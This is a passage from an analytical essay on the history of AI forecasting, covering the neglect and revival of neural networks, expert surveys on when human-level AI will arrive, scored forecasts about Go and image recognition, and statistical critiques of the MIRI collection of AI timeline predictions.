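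Olazaran (1996) later argued, in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, that people read *Perceptrons* as a refutation of all neural networks because symbolic AI was by then established and this reading helped to justify it. His school of sociology does not explain the end of a scientific dispute by saying that one side was right, so he was likely to stress social causes. But his account also includes a simpler cause, that Rosenblatt's side could not train networks with several layers.

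Once researchers had left the method, others began to treat their absence as evidence against it. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon listed "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about intelligence as evidence for the symbolic approach.

Minsky's and Papert's recollections of their book changed with the popularity of neural networks. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". By 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert complained that AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, although more than half of it described things perceptrons could do.

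### Neural networks fell out of favour twice

Textbooks are better evidence than memories because they were written before anyone knew how things would turn out. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, the most widely adopted of the early AI textbooks, never mentioned neural networks, although he specialised in machine learning and computer vision, the two areas they now dominate. Elaine Rich dismissed them briefly in 1983 on the grounds that none of the many earlier attempts had "met with any degree of success", as Communications of the ACM quotes her. She was judging past work, not making a forecast, but students who relied on these books would have been unlikely to choose neural networks as their subject.

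Paul Werbos had already published a solution to the training problem, a version of *backpropagation*, in a 1974 thesis. The method measures the error in a network's answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to it, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce it. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival, says in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 course, that he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams reinvented the method in 1981. They tried it on one problem, found that it did not work very well and dropped it. Hinton went back to the same problem in 1985 and found that the method worked, so even researchers who believed in neural networks had underrated it for four years.

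Their 1986 paper in *Nature* made the method famous. In 1994 the head of the AI group at Manchester University described the field as mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three "islands of success", the most recent being neural networks. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that neural networks had been "extremely popular in the early 1990s". IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes both neural networks and symbolic AI as unfashionable by the 1990s, but for neural networks that is true only of the end of the decade. Neural networks were in fashion during the worst of the AI winter, so opinion of this method did not simply follow the field's fortunes.

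The second fall came in the late 1990s, when many researchers moved to support vector machines, which classify examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. These took less skill to use, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory behind them. Simard and colleagues, writing long before the revival, recorded that in 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), the main neural-network conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. This doesn't prove prejudice, since those papers may have been weaker.

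Two bets from 1995 come closer to forecasts. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would use big neural networks like those of 1995. Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why such networks worked well on large collections of data. Both men lost. Bell Labs networks had been reading cheques in commercial machines since 1996, and other companies used neural networks to detect credit card fraud.

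A result from Simard and colleagues at Microsoft also counted against Vapnik. Their network misread 0.4% of a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best result they knew of, while the best support vector machine in their comparison misread 0.6%. But the difference was only about 20 digits, so someone who preferred support vector machines lost very little accuracy on the problems people were then working on.

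### What the winners remember

Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and much of the familiar story that this work was neglected comes from them. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that people had thought him "completely crazy". Bengio recalled in Fortune (2019) that funding had been hard to get until the Canadian government provided some.

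In his Turing lecture, Hinton listed several rejections. Around 2007, NIPS turned down a paper on deep learning because it had already accepted one on the subject. In about 2009, a reviewer told Bengio that neural networks had no place at another leading machine-learning conference. In a third case, LeCun had a vision system that beat the existing ones, but a reviewer complained that the work taught nothing about vision because the system had learned everything from data.

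These stories are probably true, but they don't show how common such treatment was. Scientists remember unjust rejections, and nobody collects the rejections of methods that went on to fail. At least one complaint dates from before the outcome was known. In early 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from the main computer vision conference and called the reviews ridiculous in his withdrawal letter. Another conference accepted the paper that year.

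The Canadian money came through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR says that one of its fellowships helped bring Hinton to Canada in 1987, and that in 2004 it began a research programme that included LeCun and Bengio. The programme, which Hinton directed until 2013, cost about $10 million over ten years, around 1% of what Strategic Computing had added to American spending in the decade from 1983. The timetable for CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) lists Hinton teaching an efficient way to train deep networks and Bengio lecturing on "Deep Architectures for Baby AI", five years before most of the field took notice of deep learning.

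Besides CIFAR, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland and a few company laboratories helped keep the method alive. But a programme of CIFAR's size could matter a great deal only because other funders were offering so little.

### Polls about human-level AI, 2005 to 2013

No poll covers the 1990s, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 1991 that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". He was promoting a rival approach, though, so he had reason to describe the field as stuck.

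Polling resumed in 2005. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) collects the polls' results and exact wording. William Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, few of whom worked in AI. A year later, organisers polled the audience at AI@50, a conference marking the anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. Bruce Klein, an enthusiast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), polled 888 people in 2007. Unlike most AI research, which aims at narrow applications, AGI research aims directly at machines with general intelligence.

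Seth Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 people at the AGI-09 conference, 17 of whom were active in AI research. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the answers of 35 people at a meeting on the effects of AGI. Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of the later polls, surveying four groups in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

| Poll | Respondents | Event | Median date |
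|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology specialists | Power and knowledge to build an equivalent of the human brain | 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Conference audience, including several dozen students and postdocs | Computers simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| Klein, 2007 | 888, mostly the pollster's readers or acquaintances | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | 2030–2050 |
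| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference participants | AI passes the Turing test | 2040 (even chance) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 conference participants | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 (even chance) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | Machines do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 (even chance) |

AGI conferences select for optimists, because attendees have usually decided that AGI is worth working on now. *Timeline of AI timelines* reports that nearly half of 60 respondents at another such conference in 2011 expected AGI before 2030. Walsh (2017) noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that AGI conference participants were also the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's sample, with 72 of the 170 answers, and the most likely to reply.

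The groups' separate medians were 2040 for the AGI group, 2048 for a group from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for members of the Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom also report 2050 for the 29 respondents from among the 100 most-cited AI researchers. AI Impacts lists 2040 for them, but this is probably a copying error, because all three of its dates for that group match the combined results. Enthusiasts therefore brought the overall median forward by roughly ten years. Only 10% of the Greek members replied, so that group may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

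Differences in who took part explain less of the gap between these polls and the gloomier ones of 2005 and 2006. The AI@50 audience included founders of the field, yet about 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never". Matching "every aspect of human intelligence" is a harder standard than being able to do most professions, and nobody asked the audience for probabilities. People asked when something *will* happen may give a date by which they feel nearly sure it will have happened. The median year that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave for a 90% chance was 2075, close to Bainbridge's 2085.

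The AGI-09 participants changed their predictions by only a few years when they assumed the field would receive an extra $100 billion, so these optimists were not counting on a funding boom. Seven of the 21 expected AI to do work worthy of a Nobel prize within 20 years, according to *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, destinyland's summary on the technology site Slashdot.

The most pessimistic result came from the least formal poll. Starting in about 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked around ten AI experts how much of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. About half answered between 5% and 10%. At a steady pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

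That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that progress stays steady. Suppose a subfield has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years and its speed then doubles every 20 years. It covers another 20% in the next two decades and 40% in the two after that, and finishes about 48 years from the time of asking instead of 180. Hanson asked about acceleration, and only one of the six experts who answered had seen any. His respondents were specialists describing what they knew best, so their answers are the clearest sign of pessimism among working researchers, though ten conversations are a small sample.

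These polls can't yet show that experts were too pessimistic about human-level AI, but we can calculate how wrong they would be for a given arrival date. If a machine that fits each poll's definition arrived at the end of 2026, Müller and Bostrom's median would be 14 years too late, with a horizon ratio of 0.5, and Bainbridge's would be 59 years too late, with a ratio of 0.26. If it arrived in 2060, Müller and Bostrom's median would be 20 years too optimistic, while Bainbridge's would still be 25 years too pessimistic.

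### The optimists of the slump

A few people published much earlier dates. In a 1998 paper, Hans Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to about 100 trillion operations a second and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. He attributed AI's slow progress to the computers its programs ran on, which for decades had performed about a million instructions a second. Since 1990 the power available to AI programs had roughly doubled each year, and he thought this was why ideas people had written off were starting to work.

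Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, extrapolated computing power further. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists 2023, 2049 and 2059 as his predictions from 2001, but these were dates for hardware. He expected $1,000 to buy 20 quadrillion calculations a second in 2023, about the capacity he attributed to one brain. Graphics cards at around that price were still dozens of times slower that year. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that a "singularity", a period of explosive technological change, would come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) explains that 2045 is when he expected hardware to far exceed the power of all human minds together.

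The standard objection to Moravec and Kurzweil was that intelligence needs software as well as hardware, and that no known way of producing the software would succeed by 2045. This was a strong objection when applied to symbolic AI, because people had to write the rules and faster machines did not speed up that work. But a larger neural network trained for longer on more data usually becomes more capable, so extra computing power supplies part of the missing software. Moravec and Kurzweil had not shown that this would happen, but their critics were wrong to treat software as a problem that better hardware could not help solve.

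Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean of his forecast in blog posts from 2009 and 2011. He reasoned that computing power would keep growing and that neuroscientists were beginning to understand how the brain learns. His forecast is not settled, but it looks much less eccentric in late 2026 than when he made it.

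### Go and image recognition

Forecasts about the board game Go can now be checked. Go has far more possible moves at each turn than chess, and it is hard to tell who is winning, so the methods behind Deep Blue did not transfer well. In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at the game. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted a champion-level machine within ten years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom also estimated about a decade, assuming that programs would keep gaining one amateur grade a year.

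DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016. The table also includes two forecasts about the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. These are scored using a 2025 experiment in which judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute chats. But Kurzweil had a much longer conversation in mind, and AI Impacts notes that people at AGI-09 may not have agreed on what the test was.

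| Forecast | Made | Date forecast | Outcome used | Error in years | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut: computer beats people at Go | 1997 | 2097 or later | 2016 | −81 or lower | 0.19 or lower |
| Hsu: champion-level Go machine | 2007 | 2017 | 2016 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Coulom: computer beats top Go players | 2014 | 2024 | 2016 | −8 | 0.2 |
| Bostrom: computer beats Go champion | 2014 | 2024 | 2016 | −8 | 0.2 |
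| Kurzweil: Turing test | 2005 | 2029 | 2025 | −4 | 0.83 |
| AGI-09 median: Turing test | 2009 | 2040 | 2025 | −15 | 0.52 |

Every error is negative, whereas none of the scored forecasts from 1954 to 1973 clearly erred in that direction. But the six rows cover only two events. Hut was not an AI researcher, and writers like to quote his forecast because it was so wrong. Coulom's forecast is the most telling, because few people knew more about computer Go. He and Bostrom based their forecasts on the programs of the day, which chose moves by playing out huge numbers of partly random games. AlphaGo added deep neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated who was ahead. Hsu got the date almost right but for the wrong reason, because he expected massive search like Deep Blue's to succeed.

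Sandberg and Bostrom also asked their respondents a nearer-term question, how likely IBM's Watson was to win its televised match on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The median answer was 64.5%. Watson won, so the median respondent had expected the right outcome, though without much confidence.

There are no well-known dated forecasts for image recognition, but past results from the ImageNet contest suggest what an informed observer would have expected. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right label was not among the program's five guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network built by Hinton and two students, cut it to 15.3%, while the next best entry had an error rate of 26.2%. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credit this result with the rapid adoption of deep learning in computer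 vision.

If the winning error rate had kept falling by 2.4 percentage points a year, as it had the previous year, it would have reached AlexNet's level in late 2015 or early 2016. If it had instead fallen by the same proportion each year, it would have taken until about 2017. AlexNet's result therefore came three to five years ahead of a simple trend, though that trend is based on only one year's change. The runner-up in 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the established methods appear to have stalled.

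### How reasonable was the pessimism?

There is strong evidence that experts were pessimistic about neural networks, much of it from before the revival, but only weak evidence that they were pessimistic about AI as a whole. In most polls that asked for probabilities, respondents expected an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, which is not very pessimistic after a long slump. The gloomier answers came from people outside AI, were responses to a harder question, or were gathered in a handful of conversations.

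Whether researchers were too pessimistic about neural networks depends on the year. In the 1970s they had good reason to work on something else, because nobody had shown how to train networks with several layers. But the proofs did not apply to those networks, as Block had pointed out in print, so researchers had no good reason to consider the question settled.

In the late 1990s, support vector machines worked about as well as neural networks and were easier to use. Hinton later said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Someone who had known this in 1995 would still have had to wait for faster hardware. Simard and colleagues estimated that hardware had become about 30 times faster in the eight years before their 2003 paper, which means that its speed doubled roughly every 1.6 years. At that rate, the ten doublings needed for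 a thousandfold gain would have taken until 2011, and a three-thousandfold gain would have taken until about 2014. AlexNet arrived between those dates, in 2012.

But nobody in 1995 knew how much faster computers needed to be, and a researcher who guessed correctly would still have faced some 16 years of modest results. Most researchers could not have built a career on such results, so choosing another method was sensible even for someone who thought neural networks would eventually outperform other methods.

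By 2012, reviewers who still rejected neural network research because the system had learned everything were ignoring recent evidence. In 2009, Hinton and two students had matched, within months, a speech recognition system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade, and in 2011 a neural network beat people at recognising traffic signs. The funders' mistake was older and easier to avoid. They only had to believe that the chance of success was worth about a million dollars a year, roughly what the Canadian programme cost.

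## Do the collections of AI forecasts show a cycle?

Historians remembered most of the forecasts scored so far, or someone later chose to quote them. A systematic search should give a fairer sample because it also finds forecasts that nobody found striking. The best-known search for forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive began at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

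### How loose statements became dates

MIRI commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature back to 1950 for predictions about AI. They found 257, some of which were undated arguments, such as that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

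Few of the 95 forecasts stated both a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single date. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if the forecaster gave it a 50% chance. If someone gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, he kept that date unchanged. He had to choose how to read other phrases. "Within thirty years" could be a range, with its midpoint 15 years ahead, or a deadline 30 years ahead.

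AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 forecasts. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and entries that were not about general AI, and added a few forecasts that the search had missed. It also removed repeat forecasts that the same person made within ten years. This stops prolific forecasters from counting several times, but it also removes most of the revisions, which a test for overreaction needs. For example, the rule cannot keep all three of I.J. Good's forecasts from 1959, 1962 and 1965.

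AI Impacts coded the statements differently too. Where the wording allowed, it recorded a likely year, the earliest by which the forecaster implied that human-level AI would probably exist, and an unlikely year, the latest by which the forecaster implied that it probably would not. "In about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only an unlikely year, 2080. A statement that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gives a likely year of 3000, even if the forecaster expects it much sooner.

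The choice of coding alone can move the typical forecast by seven years. With Armstrong's coding, the median date in the cleaned collection is 2030. With AI Impacts' coding, the median likely year is 2037 and the median unlikely year is 2033.

### A mistaken result about experts

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 62 forecasts by experts looked much the same as 33 by non-experts, which suggested that expertise added nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date. One of its eight possible entries was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained hunch or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Armstrong and Sotala took this entry to mean that the forecaster was an expert, and they agree that the finding rests on an error.

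As a result, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter had counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article, had counted as an expert. Good and Hans Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong then compared forecasters by field, with these results:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
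| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are so small that one or two forecasts can noticeably shift a percentage. Even so, the forecast horizon seems to depend heavily on who makes the forecast, so a change in the mix of forecasters can look like a change of opinion.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed looked like the rest of the collection, and inferred that newer forecasts probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all of the ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two thirds of the twenty-year forecasts and one third of the thirty-year ones. The failed forecasts have an average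 horizon of 16.7 years, compared with 20 for the whole set, even though opinion never changed. So if the failed forecasts and the whole set look alike, early and late forecasters must have differed in some way.

### Why a trend over time is not a test of a cycle

AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a forecast and its horizon, so later forecasts had slightly longer horizons. Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation r into a quantity z that varies in a nearly normal way, shows how uncertain this is. With 65 independent forecasts:

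z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = 0.131

standard error of z = 1/√(65 − 3) = 0.127

95% interval for z = 0.131 ± 1.96 × 0.127, or −0.118 to 0.380

Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.36, so horizons may have shortened slightly, stayed the same or lengthened moderately. The real uncertainty is greater, because forecasters influence one another and a few of them named extremely distant dates. If the collection carries only as much information as 30 independent forecasts, the interval widens to between −0.24 and 0.47.

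Even a precise estimate of the correlation between a forecast's date and its horizon would be little evidence for or against a cycle. Suppose forecasters name a date 20 years ahead in every summer and 40 years ahead in every winter, and a collection covers five alternating periods of equal length, starting with a summer, with the same number of forecasts from each. The correlation would be zero even though expectations follow the cycle perfectly. If horizons instead lengthened steadily for 50 years, the correlation would be close to 1 without any cycle.

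A comparison of forecasts made before and after 2000 has the same weakness, because the earlier set combines the optimism of the 1960s with views from the winter of the 1990s. AI Impacts found the two sets similar. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce.

The forecasts from before 1980 do suggest unusual optimism in the first summer. All six have horizons below the collection's median of 30 years. A forecast drawn at random has about an even chance of being below the median, so the chance that six would all be below it is about (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 1.6%.

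That figure overstates the evidence, because AI Impacts picked out the group after seeing the data. Six horizons above the median would have been just as striking, and counting that outcome too doubles the probability to 3.1%. AI Impacts could also have divided the forecasts at 1975 or 1990 instead of 1980. Someone free to pick any six consecutive forecasts would usually find six on the same side of the median, just as 65 coin tosses have about a 65% chance of including at least six heads or six tails in a row. Choosing the oldest forecasts is much less arbitrary, so the pattern is still some evidence. The calculation also treats the six forecasts as independent, although most came from founders of the field who knew one another.

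### Who was speaking in each period

About 70% of the 65 forecasts come from three groups, as Muehlhauser found by sorting them. Five are by the earliest AI scientists and 18 by a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s. Another 23 come from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, but the total requires 19.)

MIRI had connections to many of these people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the futurists, co-founded MIRI, which also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts if they had done the search.

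The mix of forecasters also changed along with the cycle. AI Impacts' breakdown by field has 18 forecasts from before 2000, seven by AI researchers and eight by futurists. The AI researchers' forecasts are mostly very early, while many of the futurists' date from the 1990s. Comparing the first summer with the winter of the 1990s therefore largely means comparing AI's founders with outside enthusiasts. So few people in either group made forecasts in both periods that no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the period from the effect of who was forecasting.

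The collection has almost no forecasts from the boom between those two periods. From 1971 to 1992 it has only the three by Moravec and David Waltz. Waltz's forecast and Moravec's book *Mind Children* both appeared in 1988, when conference attendance was already falling, so the collection probably has none from the boom years of 1980 to 1985. The gap is partly because the search missed some forecasts. The collection lacks Ray Solomonoff's dated milestones of 1985 and several other forecasts that Muehlhauser came across.

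The timing of the forecasts doesn't fit a pattern in which researchers offered dates in good times and kept quiet in bad ones. Forecasts of human-level AI were scarce throughout the expert-systems boom and became more common in the mid-1990s, when the field was deep in a winter. A commenter on Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* put the gap at about 1978 to 1994. Memories of the failed deadlines of the 1960s, and the field's focus on narrow products in the 1980s, explain the gap better than a shortage of money does. Forecasts from the 1990s may also look more common because futurists' mailing lists left a record that is easier to search.

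Some researchers who published no forecasts may have had firm opinions but withheld them for tactical reasons. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference at Lake Como on the social implications of machine intelligence, where John McCarthy, Donald Michie and others predicted risks from their research but also maintained that it was too early to speculate about its effects on society. Powell considers the second claim disingenuous.

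Published forecasts can show a false cycle if the mix of people publishing changes. If half of all researchers always expect AI in 20 years and the other half in 60, and four optimists publish for every pessimist during a boom, the average published forecast is 28 years. If equal numbers publish during a slump, the average rises to 40 years, although nobody has changed their mind. A real cycle could also be hidden if ordinary researchers go quiet in a slump and only enthusiasts keep publishing. The prominence of futurists in the 1990s suggests that this may have hidden some of the pessimism.

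The collection also leaves out the most pessimistic people of the early decades. Armstrong noticed that no dated forecast from before the 1990s looked more than 50 years ahead. Early sceptics tended to say AI was impossible, which gave him no date to record, whereas later ones were more likely to say it would take a century or two. The first summer therefore looks more hopeful in the data than it was.

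### Public statements compared with surveys

To estimate how much selective publication distorts the record, AI Impacts compared seven groups of survey answers with public statements by similar people. Three survey medians fell within the range of the comparable statements, and one was two years earlier. The other three were later by 7, 11 and 23 years, with the largest gap in William Bainbridge's poll of technology specialists. AI Impacts concludes that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements do.

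This comparison is weaker than it looks because AI Impacts used Kruel's interviews both as surveys and as public statements. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel asked 37 experts when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no global catastrophe intervened. Twenty gave full answers, and their median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

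By its counts, the interviews supplied 10 AGI researchers and 13 other AI researchers to the MIRI collection, which has only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers from 2000 onwards. Most of these researchers' "public statements" were therefore replies to an interviewer, and the gap between surveys and unprompted statements could be larger than it appears.

The gap was probably larger in the 1960s as well. All six of the early public forecasts had horizons below 30 years, but in the 1972 poll that Michie reported, roughly 38% of respondents expected human-level AI within 30 years. The probability that six respondents picked at random would all have had horizons that short is 0.38⁶, or about 0.3%.

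So the early forecasters were much more optimistic than the field as a whole, unless optimism had fallen sharply by 1972. Comparing their statements with later surveys would greatly exaggerate the decline in expert optimism. AI Impacts compared the 1972 poll with ten polls from 2005 onwards, and only two of the later polls had a longer median horizon.

### Surveys from 1972 to 2026

Surveys reach people who would not have volunteered a forecast, although enthusiasts may still be more likely to reply. AI Impacts lists 20 surveys up to 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked nearly the same questions as surveys from 2016 and 2022. The list also includes surveys by Toby Walsh in 2017, Gruetzemacher in 2018 and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, in 2019. The newest figure comes from an expert panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters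 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Each horizon below is the number of years from the survey to the median predicted date or, if the survey asked for probabilities, to the median year given for a 50% chance.

| Survey | Phase | Sample | Event | Median horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | No clear phase | Computer scientists in or near AI | Adult human level | 42–50 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | Partial recovery | Technology specialists | Equivalent of the human brain | 80 |
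| AI@50, 2006 | Partial recovery | Conference audience | Every aspect of human intelligence | Over 50 |
| Klein, 2007 | Partial recovery | Mostly the pollster's readers or acquaintances | Surpasses human level | 23–43 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Partial recovery | AGI conference | Turing test | 31 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Partial recovery | Conference on AGI's effects | Human-level machine intelligence | 39 |
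| Kruel, 2011–2012 | Start of summer | AGI and other AI researchers | Human level in science and programming | 23–24 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Summer | Four groups, the largest from AGI conferences | Most human professions | 27–28 |
| Expert Survey, 2016 | Summer | Machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply | 45 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Summer | AI experts | Human-level AI | 44 |
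| Gruetzemacher, 2018 | Summer | Attendees of three AI conferences | Human-level AI | 56 |
| GovAI, 2019 | Summer | Machine-learning authors | Human-level AI | 40 |
| Expert Survey, 2022 | Summer | Machine-learning authors | As in 2016 | 38 |
| Expert Survey, 2023 | Summer | Authors from a wider range of AI venues | As in 2016 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Summer | Expert panel | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | 24, if it happens by 2100 |

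There were no surveys between 1972 and 2005, so these medians can't be used to compare a clear summer with a clear winter, only the present summer with the recovery that led up to it.

In the current AI summer, the median horizon at first rose, from 27 or 28 years in 2012–2013 to 45 in 2016, even as funding grew. That rise runs against the idea that optimism grows with the field's fortunes, but it may partly reflect differences between the surveys. The 2016 respondents were machine-learning researchers in general rather than mainly AGI enthusiasts, and they were asked when AI could do every task, not just most professions.

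The wording of a question can affect forecasts far more than the mood of the field does. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the 2023 respondents gave a median more than 69 years later when the question was about the full automation of labour. Survey results also depend on the statistical method. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. A 15-year gap between two surveys that differ in wording or method is therefore poor evidence that opinion changed.

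Close agreement between surveys can also be misleading. In *A summary of AI surveys*, Grace (2015) thought the main reason the polls of 2009 to 2013 gave such similar dates was probably that people talk to each other and hear of the same famous predictions.

The Expert Surveys allow the cleanest comparison because their questions barely changed. The median horizon fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Seven years of that drop are simply the time that passed between the first and last surveys. The other 14 reflect a change in the predicted date, from 2061 to 2047, and 13 of them came between the last two surveys. This fits the claim that horizons shorten in a boom, but it also fits researchers learning steadily from better AI systems. To tell the two apart, we would need to see how researchers' forecasts respond to a slump.

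The 2026 horizon looks the same as the 2023 one, but its median year of 2050 is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that the event has happened. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The panel's conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at about 2057, or 31 years ahead. This is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

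### What the data rule out and what would settle the question

The collections make a strong, steady trend in horizons unlikely. They also count against two popular explanations that leave no room for a cycle. The first is that forecasters always place AI about 20 years away. In the group of 62 that Armstrong and Sotala treated as experts, 34% of forecasts were 16 to 25 years ahead, which shows some preference for that range, but about two thirds fell outside it. The second is that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and horizon.

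Forecasters would not have been foolish to keep predicting that AI was the same number of years away. If AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year, and people learn nothing new while they wait, the median forecast is always 30 years away.

The data can't rule out a cycle that moves expert horizons by ten years or so. Suppose the typical horizon is 20 years in summers and 30 in winters, and the standard deviation of individual forecasts is a factor of two. We would then need about 46 independent forecasts from each phase, all from comparable people answering comparable questions, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The MIRI collection has six forecasts from before 1980, almost none from the 1980s, and perhaps ten from the 1990s by a different kind of forecaster.

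More data of the same kind would not help much. *Forecasting AI Progress Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* cites a count by AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions as of 2018. But the surveys on AI Impacts' list up to 2013 have about that many respondents in total, and 888 of them come from Bruce Klein's poll. Newer collections have the same selection bias as older ones. *2025 in AI predictions* gathers a convenience sample each year, and acknowledges that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

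For past cycles, a better sample would come from documents that people wrote regularly, whether the field was optimistic or pessimistic. Muehlhauser suggests comparing every edition of every major AI textbook. Grant proposals might also work, although applicants had a reason to sound hopeful. Researchers would have to choose the documents before reading them, and count both forecasts of "never" and documents with no forecast as results.

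Testing whether experts overreact in the present cycle requires asking the same experts the same question repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this. In 2025 and again nine months later, it asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale whose top level, 10, means a development as momentous as the arrival of humans. The experts' average rose by only 0.2, but 15% of participants moved up by more than a full level and 11% moved down by as much. A new sample each time would have hidden those individual changes. To show whether experts revise too far in both directions, the panel would have to continue through a slump and include enough questions that resolve within a few years.

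## Why might expectations follow funding, and funding follow expectations?

The surviving forecasts don't rule out a cycle of about ten years in expert horizons, and several causes could produce one. Experts may expect the recent pace of progress to continue. Optimists may join the field during booms and leave during slumps. Researchers who depend on sponsors may promise more than they believe. Promises may raise money that pays for results and further promises, until a promise fails. Or real successes and failures may change both funding and beliefs. Anyone who wants to correct a forecast needs to know which cause is at work, because only some of them make the forecast wrong.

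### Projecting recent progress

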